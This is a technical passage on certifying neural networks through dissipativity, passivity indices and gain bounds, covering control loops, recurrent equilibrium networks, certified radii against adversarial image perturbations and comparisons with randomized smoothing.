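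The limits on the plant are also correct. Before rounding, ν is −0.1455, and a plant exactly at the limits (0.1455, −1) has the sector [−0.89, 7.76]. GELU's steepest downward slope is −0.129, which turns the loop's subtraction into addition, so a plant gain of 1/0.129, or about 7.76, returns a signal as large as the original. If the plant instead reverses its input, GELU's steepest upward slope, 1.129, limits the size of the plant's gain to 1/1.129, or 0.89.

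The same inequalities bound the effect of a perturbation on the loop. Here a signal's size is the square root of its squared norm integrated over time, and the runs with and without the perturbation start from the same state. A disturbance at the input of the plant with gain 5 changes the plant's output by at most 1/0.054, or about 18.5, times the disturbance's size. The true factor is 14.1. For an error in the network's measurement, the bound is about 6.5.

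A negative index therefore means that the other component in the loop must make up the shortage. This holds even for a negative output index, which would make a classifier's certificate useless. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a plant that is unstable on its own, with an output index of −0.2, and a controller with an input index of 1. If the measurement has no error, the closed loop has an output index of at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and so a gain of at most 1.25. The closed loop's true output index is 1.8. The estimate is low because the plant's shortage is worst for constant signals, while the controller's excess is smallest for very fast ones, so adding the indices combines two worst cases that never occur together.

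### Storage in networks with memory

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so the pointwise inequality for feedforward networks no longer works. For example, the network x₊ = 0.5x + u has a single number x as its state, x₊ as its next state and y = x as its output. If two runs start from the same state, differ by 1 in their first input and agree in every later input, their outputs differ by 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. After the first step, the input difference Δu is zero but the output difference Δy is not, so γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|² is negative for every γ.

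A storage function accounts for the delay. The requirement becomes

V(Δx₊) − V(Δx) ≤ s(Δu, Δy)

at every step. For this network, V = 2Δx² and γ = 2 satisfy it, because the right-hand side exceeds the left by 2(Δu − Δx/2)². As with LipKernel's convolutions, adding the inequality over all steps gives the bound, here a gain of at most 2 for runs that start in the same state.

That gain applies to whole sequences, which matters when an attacker can alter every step. Changing 100 inputs by 0.01 each gives a perturbation of size 0.1. With a gain of 2, the output can then change by up to 0.2, and the bound allows all of that change to occur at a single step. If the attacker changed only one input by 0.01, the output could change by at most 0.02.

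In discrete time, a passive network also needs a direct path from input to output. Suppose the output depends only on the current state, as in the example. Two runs that start in the same state but receive different inputs have Δy = 0 at the first step, so the supply Δu·Δy is zero, yet their states differ at the next step. A storage function that is positive for every nonzero state difference would then have to increase without any supply, which violates passivity.

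### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a recurrent network that can have a chosen incremental supply rate from the start. It consists of a linear system with activations in a loop around it. With the biases left out, the equations are

x₊ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,
w = σ(v), where v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u,
y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u.

The activations w appear on both sides of the second line, so computing them requires solving an equation at every step. This equation may have more than one solution. For example, w = ReLU(2w − 1) holds for both w = 0 and w = 1. A unique solution exists if 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ has only positive eigenvalues for some diagonal Λ with positive entries, which for a single unit means D₁₁ < 1. Ordinary deep networks are the special case in which D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so the units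 can be evaluated one after another.

The certificate combines a storage function V = ΔxᵀPΔx with the slope inequality that LipSDP uses for feedforward networks. The condition is that

s(Δu, Δy) − [V(Δx₊) − V(Δx)] ≥ 2ΔwᵀΛ(Δv − Δw)

for all Δx, Δw and Δu. For activation slopes between 0 and 1, this implies the dissipation inequality. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the corresponding condition for stability guarantees a unique w as well. Setting Δx and Δu to zero in the strict version shows why, since what remains implies the eigenvalue condition on D₁₁.

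Revay and colleagues use a direct parameterization, as sandwich layers do, so the condition holds throughout training. The user chooses Q, S and R in advance, for instance to fix a gain bound or a passivity index. The guarantee is incremental and global, meaning it holds for every pair of input sequences of any size. The networks are also contracting, so two runs with the same inputs but different starting states converge to each other exponentially fast.

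If a plant has δ = −0.3 and ν = 0, a designer can specify a network with δ = 0.1 and ν = 0.4. Both sums in the feedback condition then equal 0.1, so the loop is stable at every stage of training.

Solving for w at every step is slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the implicit equation with a deep feedforward network of gain at most 1, in a loop with a linear system. This made training and inference up to ten times faster, with similar performance on tasks that included system identification and feedback control. The resulting networks are contracting and have a bounded gain by design, so this guarantee is incremental too.

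### Learned models that are dissipative by construction

Engineers also train networks to imitate physical systems, and a model of a passive machine should be passive too if they are going to design a controller around it. In *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Luong and Moon (2026) compute the next state with a multilayer network and the output as Cx + Du plus a bias. They first choose D to satisfy the part of the dissipativity matrix inequality that involves only the input. Most of the remaining weights are free, and the method then computes a storage matrix P and makes Λ large enough to satisfy the rest of the inequality. The resulting dissipativity is incremental and holds for all inputs.

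The tests used a simulated mass on a spring with damping and robot arms with two and three joints. Trained on 100 noisy samples, the constrained network had a mean error of 0.143 on the spring system, compared with 0.389 for an unconstrained one. With 200 clean samples, the constraint increased the error from 0.025 to 0.031 on the spring system and from 0.024 to 0.058 on the three-joint arm. An earlier method based on differential equations took 6.3 hours to train on the spring system, while the constrained network took about eight minutes and had a smaller error.

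The need for a direct path may explain part of the lost accuracy. If a force acts only after the velocity is sampled, it cannot affect that sample, but a passive discrete-time model has to include such a dependence. The tests also provide little evidence about the incremental property in particular, because all three systems have constant mass, damping and stiffness matrices. They are therefore linear, and the plain and incremental properties coincide.

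A companion paper, *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems* (2026), uses a nonlinear two-joint arm, whose inertia changes with its position. Its recurrent network, DissipNet, is also dissipative by construction, but the storage function measures a single run relative to a rest point, so the guarantee is not incremental. On the arm, DissipNet's error was 22% to 53% lower than that of an ordinary recurrent network. A network trained with the arm's equations of motion did better than DissipNet with 200 samples and slightly worse with 400 clean ones.

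### Gain bounds for whole control loops

Certifying the plant and the network separately wastes information when both are known. One large matrix inequality can cover the plant's storage function and every layer of the network, but it grows with the number of units. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, splits this inequality into two tests linked by a quadratic supply rate. The network must satisfy the supply rate, and the rest of the loop must be stable with any network that satisfies it.

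The small-gain method is the special case in which the supply rate is a pure gain bound, with S = 0. The new method searches over general matrices, including an S that keeps information about direction. It alternates between the two sides of the problem and uses fast gain estimators such as ECLipsE for the network's early layers. The size of the matrices in the final tests depends on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

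The table shows certified incremental gains from an outside disturbance to the loop's output, each computed with the best estimator that finished in that case. The first four rows cover synthetic plants, each with an additional uncertain component and a network with 50 units per layer.

| Test system | One large inequality | New method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state plant, 60 layers | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
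| One-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five-state plant, 60 layers | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| Five-state plant, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking test, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units corrects a standard linear controller, and each thruster's force may be off by up to 5%. The disturbance is an unwanted thrust, and the output is the spacecraft's relative position and velocity. The general set-up also allows a disturbance in the network's input, such as a corrupted sensor reading.

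These guarantees are global and incremental, but the plant has to be linear apart from components that satisfy quadratic constraints for all inputs. The guarantees also ensure only that undisturbed runs approach one another. In one loop the paper constructs, which has a time-varying component, all runs converge to a common path that never settles. If one run does settle at a point, every other run settles there too.

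The incremental form has a practical advantage here because a network's biases can move the loop's resting point away from zero. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) analyzes linear plants whose controllers solve an implicit equation like the one for w above. Its certificates measured from the origin require zero biases, but its incremental certificate also covers nonzero biases and resting points other than the origin.

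### Certificates on a bounded region

Many plants cannot have a useful global certificate. In one recent test, an inverted pendulum has a motor that delivers at most 0.75 newton-metres, while gravity exerts up to 0.736 when the pendulum is horizontal. A disturbance of 0.075 can then overpower the motor. A certificate for such a plant must specify a region of states and prove that the state never leaves it, since the dissipation inequality may fail outside that region.

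Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train networks to represent the storage function and a supply rate xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu whose matrices Q, S and R depend on the state x. The controller u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx minimizes this supply rate, and the training conditions make the minimum negative everywhere except at rest, so stored energy falls. The same controller stabilizes any plant that satisfies the dissipation inequality. An automated logic solver checks the conditions on a bounded set and finds counterexamples for further training. The result is local and covers convergence to only one resting point, so it is not incremental.

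The pendulum example comes from *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026). Its training method uses projected gradient descent, an attack familiar from image classifiers, to find states and disturbances that violate the dissipation inequality, then trains on them. Afterwards, the verifier α,β-CROWN divides the region into small boxes and bounds the inequality on each. It handles the pendulum's sine function directly, whereas methods based on matrix inequalities have to replace the sine with a sector bound.

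The table gives the area of the certified region of angles and angular velocities in two tests, one with a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton-metres and the other with an uncertainty of up to 25% in the plant's input.

| Method | Area with disturbance | Area with uncertain input |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Same controller and storage function, checked by α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
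| Storage function retrained | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Controller and storage function retrained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The certified area in the disturbance test grew 78-fold, but changing the verifier alone accounts for a factor of 51. Training and verification took 32 minutes in the disturbance test and 115 minutes in the other, compared with about two seconds for the matrix inequalities.

The guaranteed bound on the gain in the disturbance test is 100, which is loose. The largest allowed steady disturbance could produce an average deviation of 7.5 (in radians and radians per second combined) without violating it, so the proof that the state stays inside the region is more informative. The certificate covers a simulation with 0.01-second steps, and the verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the resting point because it can prove only strict inequalities. The guarantee is also not incremental, so it limits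 how far a disturbed pendulum strays from upright but not how far apart two runs can drift inside the region when their disturbances differ slightly.

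## What a certificate promises about adversarial inputs, and what it does not

A gain bound limits how much a classifier's scores can change for a given change in its input, whether the bound comes from passivity indices, a matrix inequality or a product of norms. An attacker wants to change the label, which happens only when another score overtakes the highest one. Whether the bound rules this out depends on the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

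### From a bounded response to an unchanged label

Suppose class c has the highest score at the clean input, and let k be any other class. A perturbation changes the gap between their scores by Δy_c − Δy_k. This is the dot product of Δy with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so

|Δy_c − Δy_k| ≤ √2|Δy| ≤ √2γ|Δu|.

If the margin is m, every gap is at least m. The label therefore cannot change as long as

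|Δu| < m/(√2γ).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the highest score falls and the second-highest rises by the same amount while the other scores don't change.

For example, suppose a network with a proven gain of 1 gives a 28 by 28 greyscale image a score of 3.1 for "cat", 2.4 for "dog" and less for everything else. The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/1.414 = 0.495. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of norm 0.28, which cannot change the label. At 0.02 per pixel the norm is 0.56, and the certificate no longer applies. If the best proven gain were 10, the same margin would give a radius of only 0.0495.

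The calculation needs one evaluation of the network, so a deployed classifier can attach a radius to every answer. The classifier receives the attacker's version of the image, but if the certified radius there is larger than ε, the clean image lies inside the certified ball and must have the same label. A defender can therefore reject every input whose margin is at most √2γε. Brau and colleagues describe a training method, GloRo, that builds in this rule by adding an "abstain" class. An attacker may still be able to force a rejection unless the clean image has a margin of more than 2√2γε, since the perturbation can reduce the margin by at most √2γε.

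### Why a gain bound alone is empty

Multiplying all the scores by 0.01 divides both the gain and the margins by 100, so every decision and certified radius stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out more generally that dividing the output of any network with gain L by L gives a network with gain 1 and the same accuracy and robustness to attack. A constant classifier has a gain of zero and a label that no attacker can change, but it ignores its input.

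Passivity indices have the same weakness. Multiplying every score by a positive number t changes the output index from δ to δ/t and the input index from ν to tν. With t = 0.01, an output index of 0.5 becomes 50, but the attacker's task is as hard as before. A target value for δ therefore doesn't indicate robustness unless it is compared with the margins. Rahnama and colleagues argue that bounding output changes forces an attacker to add more noise to affect the decision, but their argument leaves out the margin. Their CIFAR-10 networks with spectral-norm caps that multiply to 22 would need a margin of 12.4 for a certificate at ε = 0.4.

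A large margin alone does not make a network robust. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network of gain 1 on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. The other network's margin is only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24. Only the ratio of margin to gain matters, and it has to be large on images the network classifies correctly.

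### Wrong answers, larger perturbations and other norms

The certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same throughout the certified ball, but that label may be wrong. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, it will make the same mistake on every input in the ball. Checking correctness would require the true label, which nobody has when the network is in use. Because a wrong label can be certified, certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images.

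A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius, and the usual radii are small. The standard choice for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or change all 3,072 values in the image by 0.65 of a step each. On ImageNet, where networks usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 allows about the same change per value when spread evenly.

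Many attacks instead limit the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. For an input with d values, the Euclidean norm can be up to √d times the maximum norm, so a certified Euclidean radius of r guarantees a maximum-norm radius of only r/√d. For example, a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean norm of 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74, twelve times the standard radius.

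*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that researchers have used such conversions to obtain strong maximum-norm certificates from Euclidean ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the resulting radii as inherently small. Methods that target the maximum norm directly do better. The method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) certifies 65.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 79.2% clean accuracy. The best Euclidean network discussed below trained on extra generated images, but it certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, which converts to slightly less than 2/255 per value. At 8/255, the maximum-norm method certifies only 35.8%, with 53.7% clean accuracy.

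The margin formula also holds in other norms if the gain is measured in the same norm at the input and the output. Luo and colleagues state the theorem in this general form. For the maximum norm, the factor √2 becomes 2, because the highest score can fall by γε while the runner-up rises by γε.

Some changes that barely affect what a person sees are very large in all of these norms. Turning a 5 by 5 patch of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white changes 75 values by 1 and has a Euclidean norm of 8.7, about 61 times the standard radius. Moving a sharp vertical edge sideways by one pixel changes up to 96 values and can have a norm of 9.8. Small rotations have similar effects. A certificate for small Euclidean perturbations therefore gives no useful guarantee against stickers, camera movement or changes of viewpoint.

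Text needs a different measure of distance because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small numerical amount. Brau and colleagues describe work by Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds gain with respect to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The certified radius is then a number of edits. A rewording that keeps the meaning but replaces most of the sentence would still fall outside that radius.

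### Rounding errors and pessimistic bounds

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference software while writing a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In one demonstration, the flawed software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that radius.

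One common source of error is power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below. Take a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 9 and start with a vector that points equally in both directions. The first estimate is 9.51, about 5% too low. If each of ten layers had this error, the product of the estimated norms would be too small and the certified radius about 65% too large. More iterations shrink the error, but any error that remains makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

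Low-precision arithmetic adds to the problem. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. They also approximate the matrix exponential that keeps their weight matrices orthogonal, and correct the accumulated drift once per epoch. These choices make training practical, but a certificate for the finished network should use an upper bound on the gain of the weights as stored, and allow for rounding when the network computes its scores.

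A certified radius can also be too small, which is safe but understates the network's robustness. This can happen with a global gain bound, which has to cover the steepest response anywhere, although the network may respond much less near real images. A local bound can give a larger radius, but the certificate holds only within the region that the bound covers. Suppose the gain is at most 2 within a distance of 0.5 of an image. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.35. With a margin of 3, the formula gives 1.06, but the certified radius is only 0.5 because the local bound doesn't apply beyond that distance.

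### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that cause errors.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let the margin between two classes change with a single number t, the attacker's movement away from the clean input, according to

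m(t) = 1 − 50[ReLU(t − 0.08) + ReLU(−t − 0.08)].

The label changes once |t| exceeds 0.1. The steepest slope is 50, so a certificate based on it guarantees a radius of only 1/50 = 0.02. But the slope at t = 0 is zero, so the one-step FGM attack has no direction to follow and PGD never leaves its starting point. With ε = 0.12, both attacks would miss the label change. Starting PGD from a random point would find it, but only about one start in three lands where the slope is not zero.

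The same gap appears in real networks. Pauli and colleagues compared LipKernel with an unconstrained MNIST network. At ε = 1, that network had a certified robust accuracy of 0% and an accuracy of 69.5% under PGD, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two.

Adversarial training has the same uncertainty. It is meant to minimise the worst loss within the allowed ball around each training image, but it only approximates the worst perturbation, so the loss it minimises is a lower bound on that worst loss.

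### How much current networks can certify

The strongest gain-bounded networks of 2025 and 2026 have a gain of at most 1 by construction. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which uses orthogonal convolutions. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image. The table gives both networks' results on CIFAR-10, with and without extra training images from a generative model.

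| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and takes a majority vote. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing also gives a gain bound, because changing the input by Δu changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most |Δu|/σ for any underlying classifier. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p),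 which is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on a sample of votes and has a small chance of being wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and allows a 0.1% chance of error. At those settings, a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25 the limit is about 0.8, which is why a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier in the paper's tests certified no images at radius 1, though it certified 35.3% at radius 0.75. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 cut that classifier's clean accuracy from 86.6% to 48.0%.

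Published smoothing results for CIFAR-10 usually start at a radius of 0.25, which is larger than 36/255. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) compares methods at that radius, and the best was SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training. Its certified accuracy was 74.9% and its clean accuracy 84.3%. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 must be at least as high, so it beats LipNeXt without extra images but may not beat LipNeXt with them. Smoothing has a clearer lead at larger radii. Hedayatnia's method, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying, reached 62.8% certified accuracy at 0.5, while the best network in the table reached 55.8% at 0.42.

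The gap is much wider on ImageNet.

| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with extra images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with a noise level chosen per image (Sun) | 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% |
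| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (Hedayatnia) | 1 | 79% | 64% |

The last row uses only 100 test images, so its certified accuracy could easily be off by nine points. Even so, smoothing certifies at least twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1.

Despite this lead, smoothing takes more computing time than a gain-bounded network and gives less certain certificates. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to certify an image with standard smoothing and 23 seconds with their own method, while a gain-bounded network needs only one evaluation. Hu and colleagues also consider smoothing's 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable in security-critical uses. Over 50,000 certified images, that rate could mean about 50 false certificates. Gain-bounded networks have no such sampling error, but the flaws in GloRo's software show that their certificates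 can still fail in practice.

Adversarial training without smoothing provides only accuracy under attack, not a guarantee. In the 2020 passivity study, an adversarially trained AlexNet without norm caps kept 74.1% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. LipNeXt's certified accuracy, with extra images, is now 81.7% at 0.14. At ε = 0.4, the best AlexNet in the study kept 64.3%, which is higher than LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.42. The study's networks were small by current standards. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, from a network trained on 300 million generated images, but they give no norm or radius, so that figure can't be compared directly with the others.

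### Whether a gain bound costs accuracy

Béthune and colleagues argue that limiting a network's gain does not have to reduce its accuracy. For almost any division of the input space into two classes, the signed distance to the boundary (positive on one side and negative on the other) classifies inputs the same way and has a gain of 1, because moving an input cannot change its distance to the boundary by more than the distance it moved. If the classes are a positive distance apart, a network with gain 1 can in principle classify every example correctly. They also trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which only a very flexible model can do.

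They blame the loss function for the poor accuracy that others had found. The usual loss, cross-entropy, multiplies the scores by a factor called the temperature, which most software sets to 1. An ordinary network can compensate for a small factor by making its scores larger, but a network with a fixed gain cannot. If the factor is too small, training mainly raises the average margin, even if that means misclassifying some examples. In the extreme case, the classifier with the best average margin can be barely more accurate than random guessing. With a well-chosen factor, a small network with gain 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

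Lai and colleagues argue instead that gain-bounded networks have limited capacity and cannot give every image a large margin. They prove that a network's average margin loss on the training set cannot fall far below its true error rate unless the class of networks is complex enough. They bound this complexity by the gain times the average norm of the inputs, divided by the desired margin.

That bound is too loose to support the conclusion for images. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28. With a gain of 1, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2, which makes the complexity bound about 140. The margin loss is always between 0 and 1, so a bound that large does not constrain it.

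Their experiments are more persuasive, though they partly support the opposing view. They designed a loss function that stops rewarding margins once they are large enough, so training can concentrate on other images. On ImageNet, this change alone raised BRONet's clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 36.4% to 37.6%. Part of the drop in accuracy that seemed to come from the gain bound therefore came from the loss function.

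More data and larger networks can also improve both clean and certified accuracy. Adding generated images to the training data raised the clean accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 85.0% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and its certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. The gain bound therefore had not already fixed the best combination of the two. However, these improvements require large increases in data or network size. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

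Clean accuracy still falls as the required radius grows. The same two-billion-parameter LipNeXt design has 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 36/255 but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Two images with different labels cannot both have certified radii of more than half the distance between them. Even within that limit, a network has to learn a boundary that stays far from images it has never seen. The evidence suggests that bounding the gain need not reduce accuracy much in principle, but that requiring wide margins on difficult data reduces it a great deal with present methods.

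### What the sector adds to the gain

For certifying that the label won't change, a sector's upper slope works like any other gain bound. The sector also limits the direction of the response, but for most classifiers the dot product Δu·Δy has no useful meaning. If we pad ten scores with zeros to match 784 pixels, the dot product multiplies the change in each score by the change in one arbitrarily chosen pixel. One term might then show whether the "cat" score rises when the first pixel gets brighter, which is irrelevant to defending the classifier.

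The general quadratic supply rate allows a more sensible comparison. Suppose it proves that Δy always lies within ρ|Δu| of SΔu, where the rectangular matrix S has one row per class. The gap between classes c and k then changes by at most

(|s_c − s_k| + √2ρ)|Δu|,

where s_c and s_k are the corresponding rows of S. This helps when a perturbation tends to move both scores together. For example, let the rows be (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with ρ = 0.1. The overall gain bound is √2 + 0.1 = 1.51, so a margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.23. The bound for this pair of classes is 0.2 + 0.14 = 0.34, which gives a radius of 1.46. A defender could get the same benefit without a sector, however, by bounding the gain of the score difference directly.

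The direction in which the output moves matters more when the attacker can change the input in only one direction. Consider an alarm that sounds when a score, computed from a single sensor reading, exceeds a threshold. If the score's slope lies between 0 and b, an attacker who can only raise the reading can never silence the alarm. A gain bound of b alone would not rule this out, since the score might fall as the reading rises. For inputs with many entries, the guarantee requires each relevant score to be non-decreasing in every entry that the attacker can raise, which incremental passivity does not ensure.

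A positive lower slope a also guarantees a minimum sensitivity. If the alarm's score is 2 below the threshold and a = 0.5, raising the reading by more than 4 must set off the alarm. In networks with equally many inputs and outputs, a positive ν likewise ensures that different inputs never produce the same output. This can help a defender who compares internal features to detect tampering, because a large change to the input cannot leave those features almost unchanged. A positive lower bound does not enlarge the certified radius, which depends only on the margin and the upper bound.

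A classifier with fewer scores than inputs cannot have a positive ν, but a weaker lower bound can still be useful. Suppose that, at every input, the difference between two class scores has a slope of at most b in every direction and at least a > 0 in its steepest direction. With a margin of m, the distance to the boundary between the two classes is then at least m/b and at most m/a, because a path of steepest descent must reach the boundary within a length of m/a. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, for which both bounds are 1 near the boundary, so the certified radius there equals the size of the smallest successful attack. The lower bound applies only to the steepest direction, so the score difference need not change in directions perpendicular to it.
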